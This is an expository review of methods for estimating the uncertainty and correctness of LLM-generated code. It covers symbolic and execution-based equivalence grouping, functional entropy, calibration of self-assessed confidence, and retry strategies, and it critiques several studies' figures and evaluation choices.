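Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values. For example, a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, has two paths. It returns a if a > b, and otherwise b. A function for the smaller number returns a if a < b, and otherwise b. For each path, the tool records the condition for taking it and the result as formulas. A solver then looks for values that satisfy a condition from each program but give different results. Here it would quickly find a = 2 and b = 1, for which the first function returns 2 and the second returns 1.

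Replacing > with ≥ in the first function would not change its behaviour. The two versions take different paths only when a equals b, and then both return the same number. The solver can rule out a counterexample for all numbers at once, which ordinary testing cannot do. Loops make this much harder because a loop over a list creates more paths as the list gets longer, so the search needs a limit.

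Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used a Python tool called CrossHair to search for inputs on which two programs behaved differently. If it found none within ten seconds, they treated the programs as equivalent. The algorithm also enforced transitivity, so if A matched B and B matched C, all three shared a group. Each program that was not valid code got its own group.

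These rules favour merging because they count two programs as equivalent when the pair is too complicated to analyse in ten seconds. If the analysis misses a difference between programs A and B, transitivity can also merge everything that matches A with everything that matches B. The resulting scores will tend to understate disagreement on complicated programs.

#### What the entropy score computes

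The programs in this study averaged about 200 tokens, and multiplying that many token probabilities produced numbers too small for the computer to represent. Sharma and David tried two remedies. The first normalises each program's log-probability by its length. The second replaces the model's probabilities with an equal weight of one fifth for each of the five sampled programs.

The latest version of the paper computes its final score as −Σ log p over the groups, without the probability weights in the usual entropy formula, −Σ p log p. In the paper's example, a model writes three different wrong programs with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. With base-10 logarithms, the score is 7.4. The usual entropy would be about 0.002, which would suggest near certainty about a wrong program.

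Leaving out the weights helps in that example, but it can also reverse the order of two cases. With five equally weighted programs, the unweighted score is 0.80 for a four-to-one split and 0.62 for a three-to-two split, whereas ordinary entropy is 0.22 and 0.29. The unweighted score is very sensitive to one program that behaves differently, even if the other four agree.

#### How strong the correlation is

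Sharma and David ran the evaluation on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming competition problems. For each problem, they compared the uncertainty score with the percentage of tests that the model's top-ranked program passed. On the 239 easy problems, with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the Pearson correlation was −0.56 for the length-normalised version and −0.51 for the equal-weight version. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Grouping programs with the original natural-language method gave −0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

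Sharma and David reported only "a correlation" in an earlier version of their paper. In the latest version, they call it strong in the abstract but weak in the list of contributions. "Moderate" would be fairer. Squaring −0.56 gives 0.31, so the score accounts for a little under a third of the variation in test results. With the older model, codegen-6B-mono, the correlations for the two versions of the score were only −0.24 and −0.31, or at most a tenth of the variation.

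The small gap between the two versions resembles the result for short answers, where discrete semantic entropy did about as well as the full version. This similarity suggests that most of the information comes from which programs agree.

#### Asking again with the first answer in view

Sharma and David adapted a second technique from work on factual questions. It is meant to distinguish missing knowledge from a choice between valid answers. The model writes a program, then receives the same request with that program added to the prompt and writes another. If the model has the knowledge it needs, the first program should have little influence on the second. Otherwise, the model may follow whatever program it was shown.

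Mutual information measures this influence. With i for the group of the first program and t for the group of the second, it is:

I = Σ p(i, t) ln [p(i, t) / (p(i) p(t))]

Suppose a model writes two programs, one after the other, and each is equally likely to fall into group A or group B. If the second program is always in the same group as the first, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69. If the second program's group does not depend on the first's, the mutual information is zero. Ordinary entropy is 0.69 in both cases. In principle, mutual information could therefore be used to distinguish ignorance from indifference.

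In practice it predicted correctness less well, with a correlation of −0.22 on the easy problems. Sharma and David suggest that their problems were unambiguous, so there was little harmless variation to remove. They did not test the method on ambiguous requests, where it would help most.

#### Withholding uncertain programs

Sharma and David turned the score into an abstention rule by withholding programs whose uncertainty was above a threshold. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90 per cent of its tests. They chose the threshold on half of the data, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The rule made the right decision 81.2 per cent of the time with length normalisation and 77.8 per cent with equal weights. A rule based on the model's own probability was right 36.5 per cent of the time.

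The paper gives the rate of false positives, meaning wrong programs that the rule accepted, as 0.01 per cent. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a single mistake on the benchmark's 831 problems would be 0.12 per cent. The figure is probably a proportion of 0.01, or 1 per cent, which would also make the correct decisions and the two kinds of error add up to nearly 100 per cent.

A rate of 1 per cent would still be low, but Sharma and David had removed some of the wrong programs to balance the data. If half the programs in the balanced set were correct, the length-normalised rule accepted about 32 correct programs for every wrong one and withheld about a third of the correct ones. On problems where four programs in five are wrong, that ratio would fall to about eight to one.

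### Asking a language model whether two programs match

Symbolic execution needs a tool for each programming language and works poorly on complicated code. Bouchard and colleagues instead ask a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether two programs are functionally equivalent, and it answers with a single label.

For each problem, the model under test generates one original program by greedy decoding and samples ten more at a temperature of 1. The judge replaces the NLI model in the grouping procedure for semantic entropy, and the original program starts the first group. Bouchard and colleagues then compute three scores from the groups.

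Suppose the eleven programs form groups of 6, 3 and 2, with the original in the largest:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | −Σ p ln p, with p = 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 | 0.995 |
| Normalised confidence | 1 − 0.995 / ln 11 | 0.585 |
| Set confidence | (11 − 3 groups) / 10 | 0.8 |
| Functional equivalence rate | 5 of the 10 samples match the original | 0.5 |

The second row is just functional entropy rescaled so that higher means more trustworthy. If the original had been in the smallest group, the first three rows would not change, but the equivalence rate would drop to 0.1, because only one sample would match it. The equivalence rate is a confidence score for the program the user receives, while functional entropy and set confidence describe the whole collection.

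#### Results in three languages

The experiments covered 1,711 problems: 1,055 in Python from LiveCodeBench, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL. Two OpenAI models and three Google models wrote the programs. One of the three functional scores had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The table gives the range across the five models for functional entropy and three alternatives. CodeBLEU measures the similarity of two programs by combining matches in their text, syntax and data flow.

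| Language | Functional entropy | Entropy or set count with NLI groups | Embedding similarity | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.83–0.86 | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Java | 0.63–0.70 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.66–0.69 |
| SQL | 0.67–0.84 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.73 | not available |

NLI grouping performs close to chance in nearly every setting. The grouping step is mainly responsible, because the same NLI model's estimated probability of contradiction reached 0.70 to 0.71 on Python when used directly as a graded score.

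The similarity measures do better than FindMax and FindMin would suggest, plausibly because a model asked for a maximum seldom writes a minimum by mistake. If its wrong attempts usually differ from one another in structure as well as behaviour, similarity is a rough guide to agreement even though it fails as a test of equivalence. On Java, CodeBLEU performed about as well as functional entropy and needed much less computation.

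Bouchard and colleagues attribute the weaker Java results to the language's rigid boilerplate, which leaves less room for samples to differ. The benchmark may be partly responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91 per cent of the Python competition problems but only 53 per cent of the Java ones, which are translations of the short MBPP exercises. When a strong model fails almost half of these basic exercises, some of the failures may come from unclear wording or strict tests. In those cases, samples can easily agree on a reasonable program that the tests reject.

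The normalised confidence was also fairly well calibrated on Python, with an expected calibration error between 0.04 and 0.15. Calibration was worse on Java, where the error was between 0.16 and 0.22, so good calibration in one language does not guarantee it in another.

#### How often the judge is wrong

To check the judge, Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs it had grouped. In 96 per cent of the Python groups with more than one member, all the programs gave identical outputs on the test inputs. For SQL, the figures were 93 and 97 per cent with the two models they checked, but this test was weaker because it compared only whether each query passed or failed, so two queries that failed in different ways counted as matching.

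The judge more often split equivalent programs. In Python, it put 10 to 18 per cent of programs in a different group from most of the programs that gave the same outputs. For SQL, the rate was 42 to 45 per cent among correct queries. These rates are upper bounds, since programs that match on a limited set of tests may differ on other inputs. Such splits raise the measured uncertainty, which is safer than lowering it, and the AUROC remained high despite them.

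The judge's instructions may explain part of the gap between the languages. For Python and Java, they define equivalent programs as those that give the same outputs for the same inputs, but tell the judge to ignore "minor variations in edge case handling". For SQL, they require identical results on every valid state of the database. The lenient wording for Python and Java is a questionable choice for detecting errors, because the judge may group a program that is wrong only on an empty list with the correct ones.

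The results depend only moderately on the choice of judge. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02, and with GPT-4o-mini it fell by up to 0.07. Ten GPT-4o samples for a Python problem cost 3.6 cents on average, and having the judge group them added 0.2 to 1 cent. Five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten in most settings.

### Comparing programs by running them

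When programs can run safely, their outputs are more direct evidence of whether they are equivalent than a model's opinion of their code. Bouchard and colleagues prefer execution when reliable tests and a working environment exist, and recommend their judge for cases such as private databases or missing dependencies. Ren and colleagues' method, Code-MUE, uses execution alone. It needs only inputs on which to compare the samples, not the correct outputs.

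The method draws 100 programs for each request and prepares 20 inputs. Half of these are boundary values chosen by data type, such as zero, minus one, very large numbers and empty lists. A language model writes the other half as typical examples for the task. Every program runs on every input with a five-second limit, and the system records the value returned, the type of error raised or a timeout. Each program's list of outcomes is its execution signature.

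Four inputs are enough to show how this works for FindMax and FindMin, assuming that both begin by reading the first item in the list:

| Input | FindMax | FindMin |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | 1 |
| [5] | 5 | 5 |
| [4, 4] | 4 | 4 |
| [] | IndexError | IndexError |

The agreement between two programs is the share of inputs on which their outcomes match. Here it is 0.75, because the functions produce the same outcome on three of the four inputs even though they have opposite purposes. The method's reliability depends on which inputs are tested, and boundary values that are useful for finding crashes may not reveal errors in logic.

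#### From agreement to entropy

The agreement scores for N programs form an N × N matrix W, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing W by N gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are non-negative and sum to one, so they can be treated like probabilities. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue measures how much of the collection follows one independent pattern of behaviour. The uncertainty score is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics, divided by its maximum:

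U = −Σ λ ln λ / ln N

If the programs fall into groups with complete agreement inside each group and none between groups, this reduces to ordinary entropy. W then consists of square blocks of ones, with zeros everywhere else. The block for a group of n programs has one non-zero eigenvalue, n, and dividing it by N gives the group's share of the samples. For groups of 6, 3 and 2, the eigenvalues after division are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the entropy is again 0.995. The normalised confidence is 0.585, and U is one minus that, or 0.415.

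The two measures differ when groups partly agree. Suppose half the samples are FindMax and half are FindMin. Ordinary entropy is 0.69. If the agreement between the groups is 0.75, the eigenvalues are (1 + 0.75)/2 and (1 − 0.75)/2, or 0.875 and 0.125, and their entropy is only 0.38. That is little more than half of what the score should be, given that half of the programs are completely wrong.

Partial credit also reduces the effect of invalid test inputs. Boundary values chosen by type may include inputs that the request rules out, such as an empty list for a median function. An exact comparison would put two correct programs in separate groups if they differed only on that input. With partial credit and 20 inputs, their agreement would still be 0.95, and the entropy would barely rise.

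Two programs that run out of time on the same input are never counted as agreeing. Ren and colleagues give the example of a request to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The model's programs were similar and logically correct, but they checked the numbers one by one, which was far too slow for large n, so the method reported high uncertainty. Ren and colleagues defend this as a safety feature, since a program that doesn't finish is useless. A high score can therefore indicate slow code as well as disagreement.

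#### Accuracy and cost

Ren and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks covering code completion, writing programs from descriptions, code repair and translation between programming languages. Code-MUE had a higher AUROC than methods that compare text, embeddings or program length, or that use token probabilities, in 26 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Because none of these other methods runs the programs, the results support running them but don't show whether using the matrix and its eigenvalues is better than counting identical signatures.

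The technique needs many samples. In a sensitivity test, the AUROC was 0.78 with 100 programs, 0.77 with 25 and 0.64 with only five. With 100 programs, generating them took 93 per cent of the total time and running them took less than 1 per cent. For larger projects, Ren and colleagues propose testing one function or method at a time. They tried this on one method from a class in a software repository, where the score was a low 0.09 and 18 of the 20 samples were correct.

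### What a correlation of −0.987 means

Code-MUE's most striking result is a Spearman correlation of −0.987 between uncertainty and Pass@1, for GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions to complete. Spearman's coefficient compares rankings, so sorting the tasks from least to most uncertain would almost exactly sort them from highest to lowest Pass@1.

Ren and colleagues describe Pass@1 as a binary indicator of whether the returned program passes all the tests. Binary outcomes could hardly produce this figure. If a share q of the tasks passes and no two tasks have the same uncertainty, the coefficient cannot exceed √(3q(1 − q)) in absolute value, even when uncertainty perfectly separates passes from failures. GPT-4.1-mini passes 94 per cent of the tasks, so the limit is 0.41. Ties can raise the limit, but a value near 1 would require almost all the passing tasks to have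 the same uncertainty score and almost none of the failing tasks to share it.

The published pass rates indicate a different calculation. GPT-4.1-mini's Pass@1 on 200 MBPP tasks is 58.27 per cent, or about 116.5 tasks, which is impossible if each task counts as either 0 or 1. The rates must be averages over several samples per task, so the correlation was probably between uncertainty and the share of each task's 100 samples that passed.

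The success rate and the entropy are related partly because both are calculated from the same 100 programs. If 90 of them are correct and behave alike, ordinary entropy lies between 0.33, when the ten wrong programs also behave alike, and 0.56, when they all differ. With 60 correct programs, it is at least 0.67. As long as most samples are correct, a higher success rate almost guarantees a lower entropy.

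Agreement is no longer automatically linked to correctness when most programs are wrong, and the correlation is weaker for less capable models. Mistral-7B, which passes 37 per cent of the time on HumanEval, has a correlation of −0.695, which weakens to −0.495 on QuixBugs, a set of 40 small repair tasks. These weaker correlations are better evidence of whether agreement indicates correctness when nobody knows in advance that the model is usually right.

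The AUROC figures measure how well uncertainty predicts whether a task is solved, which Ren and colleagues define as at least one of the 100 samples passing. A task with 99 failures and one success therefore counts as solved, although a user who receives one of the 100 programs will almost certainly get one that fails. For GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, the AUROC of 0.84 also rests on very few unsolved tasks, probably no more than four.

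### Agreement on a wrong program

Even a perfect equivalence test would miss a mistake that every sample shares, as with the twenty graph programs. Code-MUE has the same weakness. One HumanEval task asks for the even digits between two integers. DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, consistently wrote programs that returned even integers. Both readings give the same result for a range from 2 to 8, but 10 and 12 are even integers and not digits. Code-MUE's uncertainty was 0.0485 on its scale from 0 to 1, and none of the programs passed the tests.

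The low score is accurate because the programs behave almost identically. Ren and colleagues suspect the model's training data contained many more programs for finding even integers than for finding even digits, though they did not test this. They found a distinct cluster of similar cases in which uncertainty was near zero and no program passed.

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreement between sampled programs identifies about two-thirds of incorrect programs and misses the other third, with no false alarms on the average task.

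Drawing more samples does not reliably solve the problem either. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) studied four open code models with seven or eight billion parameters. Repeated sampling solved more tasks at first, but the gains shrank, and the models never solved some tasks. The paper also compared 17 uncertainty signals, including similarity between samples, and the best one in each setting reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70.

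## Confidence in a single program

Measures of agreement describe a set of programs, but a developer usually has one program and must decide whether to use it. The most useful number for that decision would be the probability that the program works.

### What a probability of 0.8 means

A confidence score of 0.8 is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the programs given that score work, so calibration depends on what counts as working. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 filled in missing lines in open-source Python projects. About 33 per cent of the completed lines passed all the project's tests, but only 24 per cent matched the original line exactly, so a score calibrated to one standard would be badly calibrated to the other.

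The probability that a language model gives a program measures how likely the text is. Renaming a variable can change that probability without changing what the program does, and averaging over the tokens doesn't solve this problem. Spiess and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had well-calibrated probabilities for the next token but not for whole lines. Only 52 per cent of lines with an average token probability above 0.9 passed their tests.

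Agreement among samples doesn't supply the missing probability either, since the samples may all share a mistake, as the twenty graph programs did.

### One wrong token

A single wrong token can break a program. A function that checks whether someone is at least 18 should return `age >= 18`. If the model writes `>` instead of `>=`, the function gives the wrong answer for everyone who is exactly 18, even though the rest of the code is correct. A wrong word in prose is often less serious because readers can still work out what the sentence means.

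This matters for scores that average over tokens. At each position, the model's probabilities for the next token have an entropy, which is close to zero when one token dominates. If the model splits its probability evenly between `>` and `>=`, the entropy at that position is 0.69. Most of the other tokens, such as brackets and colons, are nearly certain, so averaging hides the one position where the model hesitated. Two invented programs of twenty tokens each show the effect:

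| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropies | one of 0.69, nineteen of 0.02 | twenty of 0.10 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| Mean of the five highest | 0.154 | 0.100 |

The ordinary mean ranks program B as more uncertain, while the mean of the five highest entropies ranks program A as more uncertain. The gap between the two measures widens as a program gets longer. For example, adding 80 more tokens with an entropy of 0.02 to program A lowers its ordinary mean to 0.027 but doesn't change the mean of its five highest entropies.

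Measuring confidence by the highest token entropies also has weaknesses. Entropy may be as high when a model chooses between the variable names `total` and `result` as when it makes a choice that affects what the program does. Entropy may also be close to zero when the model writes the wrong comparison operator.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested the idea on five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of 1,000 problems each from APPS, a collection from competitive-programming sites. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the mean entropy of all tokens had an AUROC of 0.563, and the mean of the five highest token entropies had an AUROC of 0.655. One model was also tested in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, and the top-five mean again did better, scoring between 0.63 and 0.69 compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the mean over all tokens.

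For Qwen3-14B, one of the models, the paper also calculated the top-five score separately for code and comments. The AUROC was 0.716 for code tokens and 0.375 for comment tokens. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, so programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct. Comments have many acceptable wordings, which would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one this far below it. The paper recommends keeping the comments because using all the tokens gave 0.728, but a gain of 0.012 over code tokens alone, on one model, is weak evidence.

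### Adding plans and tests

*Code Is More Than Text* combines this lexical score with two others. The algorithmic score measures how consistently the model approaches the problem. The model writes ten plans, each with six to ten numbered steps in ordinary language without programming constructs, and the method compares the wording of their steps. For the functional score, the model writes ten test cases for the request, each with an input and an expected output, and the method runs the program and counts how many it passes.

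With H for the entropy of a token, z for a plan and sim for the similarity of two plans, the three scores are:

U_lex = average of the K largest values of H, with K = 5

U_algo = 1 − average of sim(z_i, z_j) over all pairs of plans

U_func = 1 − (tests passed) / (tests written)

A program that fails three of its ten tests has a functional score of 0.3. The algorithmic score is assigned to the request, so every program written for the same request has the same algorithmic score.

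The scores are on different scales, so the method replaces each one with its rank among all evaluated outputs, scaled from 0 to 1. It then adds the ranks, with weights of 0.2 for the lexical score and 0.4 for each of the others. The result orders programs but isn't a probability, so the paper reports only measures of ranking.

| Score | AUROC averaged over five models |
|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.563 |
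| Mean of the five highest entropies | 0.655 |
| Agreement between plans | 0.674 |
| Best existing method for each model | 0.696 |
| Self-written tests | 0.752 |
| All three new scores combined | 0.776 |

The tests alone account for most of the rise from 0.696 to 0.776, the paper's main comparison. When the paper left out one score at a time, using Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing the tests lowered the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617. Removing the plans lowered it by 0.009, and removing the entropies by 0.002. The paper also claims that the combination is best or tied for best everywhere, but in its results the combination wins outright in only 10 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark.

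The paper tested seven existing methods. Four use token probabilities or entropies, two compare the text of sampled programs, and one is the symbolic grouping by Sharma and David, which averaged just 0.596 on these newer models. For each of the five models, the best of the seven was a text-comparison method.

The case for plans rests partly on a separate experiment, in which Qwen3-14B solved 98 per cent of 100 MBPP problems when given a plan derived from the reference solution, compared with 54 per cent on MBPP without a plan. A correct plan is evidently enough for the model to write a correct program. But agreement among ten plans doesn't guarantee that they are correct, because a model can repeat a bad plan ten times.

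### Passing self-written tests

Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's programs work. Of the working programs, 80 per cent pass all the tests the model wrote, and the rest fail because some of those tests are wrong. Of the faulty programs, 30 per cent pass. In a batch of 100 programs, 48 working and 12 faulty ones pass, so the probability that a passing program works is 48/60, or 0.8. The probability that a failing program works is 12/40, or 0.3.

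Passing is therefore good evidence in this example, but its value depends on how often faulty programs pass. Ten tests cover few inputs, so they can all miss an error on an unusual input. A more serious problem is that the same model writes both the program and the expected outputs. The model that returned even integers when the request asked for even digits could easily write tests that expect even integers. If faulty programs passed as often as working ones, a pass would leave the probability unchanged at 0.6.

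Across the five models and four benchmarks, self-written tests had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.86 when graded against the official tests, so shared mistakes are evidently not common enough to make the tests useless. Earlier methods such as CodeT used self-written tests to choose between candidate programs, whereas the functional score uses them to assess the program that the user receives. On HumanEval with Qwen3-14B, writing and running the tests brought the total time to 3.06 seconds per problem, compared with 2.29 for the top-five entropy and 7.10 for comparing sampled programs. The main practical requirement is a safe place to run the code.

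### Asking the model whether its program works

Running code isn't always possible, and it is simpler to show the model its own program and ask whether it is correct. The model can state its confidence as a number, or it can answer "True" or "False", in which case the score comes from the probability of each word as the next token. Spiess and colleagues normalise that score:

C = P("True") / [P("True") + P("False")]

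If "True" has probability 0.60, "False" has 0.15 and other tokens share the rest, the confidence is 0.8.

They tested both forms of self-assessment, along with token probabilities, on GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. The tasks were writing short functions, completing lines and fixing one-line bugs. To judge the results, they compared each Brier score B with that of a trivial forecaster who gives every program the same confidence, the overall success rate p. That forecaster's Brier score is p(1 − p), which leads to the skill score:

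Skill = 1 − B / [p(1 − p)]

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the trivial one scores 0. Small positive scores can still be useful. Germany's weather service, for example, treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

Before any correction, almost no method beat the trivial forecaster, and the best skill score was about 0.05. GPT-3.5's stated confidence in its completed lines had a skill score of −0.92, far worse than assigning 33 per cent to every line.

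Spiess and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which uses graded examples to fit a logistic curve from raw scores to observed success. The average expected calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.03. However, when a score carries no information about correctness, Platt scaling removes the calibration error by moving every value to the overall success rate, and the score remains useless. This happened to GPT-3.5's stated confidence in the lines it completed, where the skill score rose from −0.92 to exactly 0.

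Some scores were informative after scaling. GPT-3.5's normalised True/False score reached a skill score of 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.11 on MBPP. For line completion, only the token probabilities were informative, with skill scores of 0.07 to 0.09. But adding a few similar examples to the prompt raised the skill score of GPT-3.5's self-assessment on that task from 0 to 0.15.

Scaling can take more than 64 graded examples to help, and a curve fitted on one kind of coding work may not give reliable probabilities for another. A curve fitted on one of the two sets of function-writing problems worked nearly as well on the other. But when the researchers fitted a curve for token probabilities on line completion and applied it to function writing, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

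#### Newer models and whole repositories

Later work found that more recent models still overstated their confidence. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, gave three models 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. They then asked each model how confident it was that its program worked and, separately, that the program was secure. The expected calibration error for confidence that the program worked was about 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.77 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, nearly all of it from overconfidence.

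These errors are larger than those Spiess and colleagues found for GPT-3.5's stated confidence on short functions, but the tasks were also harder. Qwen3-Coder-Next's confidence exceeded its success rate by 0.77, so fewer than a quarter of its programs worked. A model that is confident about everything will look worse calibrated as the tasks get harder, even if its self-assessment hasn't changed.

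Some of the models' apparent overconfidence about security comes from programs that didn't work. The models were prompted to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but a program counted as secure only if it passed those tests and resisted the attacks.

Asking a model to list possible vulnerabilities before stating its confidence seemed to help, lowering GPT-4o-mini's calibration error on security to about 0.07 at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1, however, the Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by always answering "12 per cent", the share of programs that were secure. Another method had a calibration error near zero, but its confidence was the share of samples that passed the real tests, so it requires the results it is supposed to predict.

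Siddiq and colleagues also tested the models on code in larger projects. In each of 125 tasks, the model received a description of a known vulnerability and up to 50,000 tokens from the affected repository, and it had to write a fix. The fix succeeded if the project still passed its own tests and the known attack no longer worked. The table shows the calibration error for stated confidence in security, and how many of all outputs had a confidence of at least 0.8 but failed:

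| Model | Error, single functions | Error, repositories | Confident failures, single functions | Confident failures, repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.70 | 17% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.16 | 0.72 | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.24 | 0.73 | 9% | 74% |

At least seven in ten fixes were confident failures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repository, because repairing a known vulnerability also differs from writing a new function. But a developer who accepted every fix with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more would have accepted mostly bad ones.

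### Confident failures

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested whether other signals reveal such failures. They paired each of their four models with stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The best of the 17 scores in each pairing had the modest AUROC mentioned earlier, between 0.598 and 0.696. Even that range is optimistic, because the best score was chosen after the results were known, and which score was best varied from one setting to the next.

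Six further scores used only the model's processing of the request, before it wrote any code. The best reached 0.70 in one setting, but in most settings the results were between 0.52 and 0.62. Such scores might identify a difficult request, but they can't reflect a mistake the model hasn't made yet.

Failing programs had high token probabilities almost throughout. On the HumanEval problems, their average token probability was only about 0.01 lower than that of passing programs. The gap widened to between 0.035 and 0.06 when only the tenth of tokens with the lowest probabilities was counted, but the two groups still overlapped heavily.

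On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that make more use of software libraries, the relationship between confidence and correctness reversed for two models. CodeLlama's failing programs had an average token probability of 0.956, compared with 0.943 for its passing ones. None of the most confident tenth of CodeLlama's or QwenCoder's programs passed, although 6.5 and 8.2 per cent of all their programs did. On the MBPP problems, filtering by confidence helped with some models. Keeping only the most confident quarter of programs raised QwenCoder's pass rate from 66 to 80 per cent but lowered OpenCoder's from 71 to 67 per cent.

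Rathnasuriya and Yang tried several remedies. Calibration gave the same result as in the older study. On BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average confidence from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill score was only 0.001. The highest skill score for any model and confidence score was 0.041.

Repeated sampling left many tasks unsolved. After 50 attempts at each of 378 MBPP tasks, CodeLlama had not solved about 90, and the two best models had not solved 45 to 50. Even when one of the attempts is correct, someone still has to identify it among the failures.

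Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95 per cent confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". When OpenCoder was asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, it wrote a program that checked for a sum of two squares. They say the other models behaved similarly, but they give no abstention rates.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made two models more confident in their failing programs. The average token probability of OpenCoder's failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, while the AUROC of its confidence changed little, from 0.523 to 0.509. DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC improved from 0.439 to 0.565 despite its increased confidence in failing programs. A model can therefore become more confident in wrong programs and still get better at ranking correct programs above them, if its confidence in correct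 programs rises more.

In an exploratory analysis of two models, the internal vectors for failing programs were more spread out than those for passing programs, even where token probabilities were similar. This suggests that the vectors contain some information about correctness that is missing from the output probabilities, but nobody has yet used it to build a working detector.

### Using uncertainty to correct programs

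A system could also use an uncertainty score to determine when to try again. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested this with three small models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. After the model wrote a program, a classifier estimated the semantic entropy from the model's internal state. If the estimate was too high, the system sampled a new program, for at most five attempts.

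This lowered the share of solved problems in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. The HumanEval evaluation used only 31 problems, and one model solved three fewer while the other two each solved one fewer. BigCodeBench, with 155 tasks, is better evidence. Two models lost three to four percentage points there, and the weakest model gained almost six.

Simple arithmetic explains how a somewhat informative score can do harm. Let f be the share of programs that the system replaces, q the share of those that were correct, and r the share of the replacements that are correct. The success rate changes by:

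f × (r − q)

Suppose the system replaces 30 per cent of programs. If 60 per cent of the original programs in that group were correct but only 50 per cent of their replacements are, the success rate falls by three percentage points. The flagged programs may well be worse than the rest, but replacing them helps only if the new programs are better than the ones they replace. This is hard to achieve when the first program was the model's most likely answer and the replacement is a random draw. This explanation is also consistent with the one gain, which occurred with a model that initially solved only 18 per cent of the tasks.

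Redrawing until a program passed the tests improved the success rate in all six combinations, by 6 to 26 percentage points. Rakasi and colleagues conclude that running tests is the only reliable trigger for redrawing. But the system appears to have used the same tests that later graded the programs, which would make some improvement almost inevitable. Their strongest uncertainty score has a similar problem, because they calculate it as the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, even though they call it P(True), the usual name for a model's self-assessment.

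A more successful method changes what the model does when it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty at the start of each line, where the model chooses the next step of the program. One version uses the entropy of the line's first token, and another uses one minus the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. When uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the model samples five short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a line of code, and keeps the line with the highest confidence.

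With DeepSeek-Coder, the share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 48 to 56 per cent. Making the model plan every program in advance reached 54 per cent, so deciding when to reason added only two percentage points. On 210 harder problems, the success rate rose from 24.7 to 26.2 per cent, or about three problems, which is reported as a relative improvement of 6.1 per cent. With Qwen-Coder, the gain on HumanEval was one problem.

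When the threshold was below 0.1, the model reasoned too often and did worse than with no reasoning. Zhu and colleagues explored thresholds on the same benchmarks they used to report results, so a developer with new problems might see less benefit. Siddiq and colleagues tested a related approach, in which models repaired programs when calibrated confidence in their security was low. The repairs fixed few vulnerabilities and often broke working code.

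### Why the results differ

The favourable and unfavourable findings conflict less than they seem to, largely because the studies tried different methods. The strongest single signal in *Code Is More Than Text* came from running the program on self-written tests, which had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.78 on MBPP. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared 17 scores, none of which uses such tests. Where the two studies measured similar things, they roughly agree. In *Code Is More Than Text*, top-five entropy had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62 on MBPP, and Rathnasuriya and Yang got 0.52 to 0.63 from average token entropy on the stricter version of that benchmark.

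AUROC also depends on the choice of problems. On the introductory APPS problems, the top-five entropy reached 0.81 for two of the five models. Those problems may vary more in difficulty than the short MBPP exercises, so a score can have a high AUROC there because it separates hard problems from easy ones. It could still be a poor guide to whether a particular solution to a hard problem is correct.

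Model size is a less convincing explanation, although the negative results come from models with at most eight billion parameters. In *Code Is More Than Text*, the combined score did better on Qwen3-14B than on Qwen3-32B, with an AUROC of 0.800 against 0.747. Qwen3-Coder-Next was also overconfident, despite having 80 billion parameters.

The newest proprietary models in these studies are GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both well behind the systems developers use in late 2026. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, but the instruction-tuning results are a reason not to assume that their confidence will be a better indicator of the mistakes that remain.

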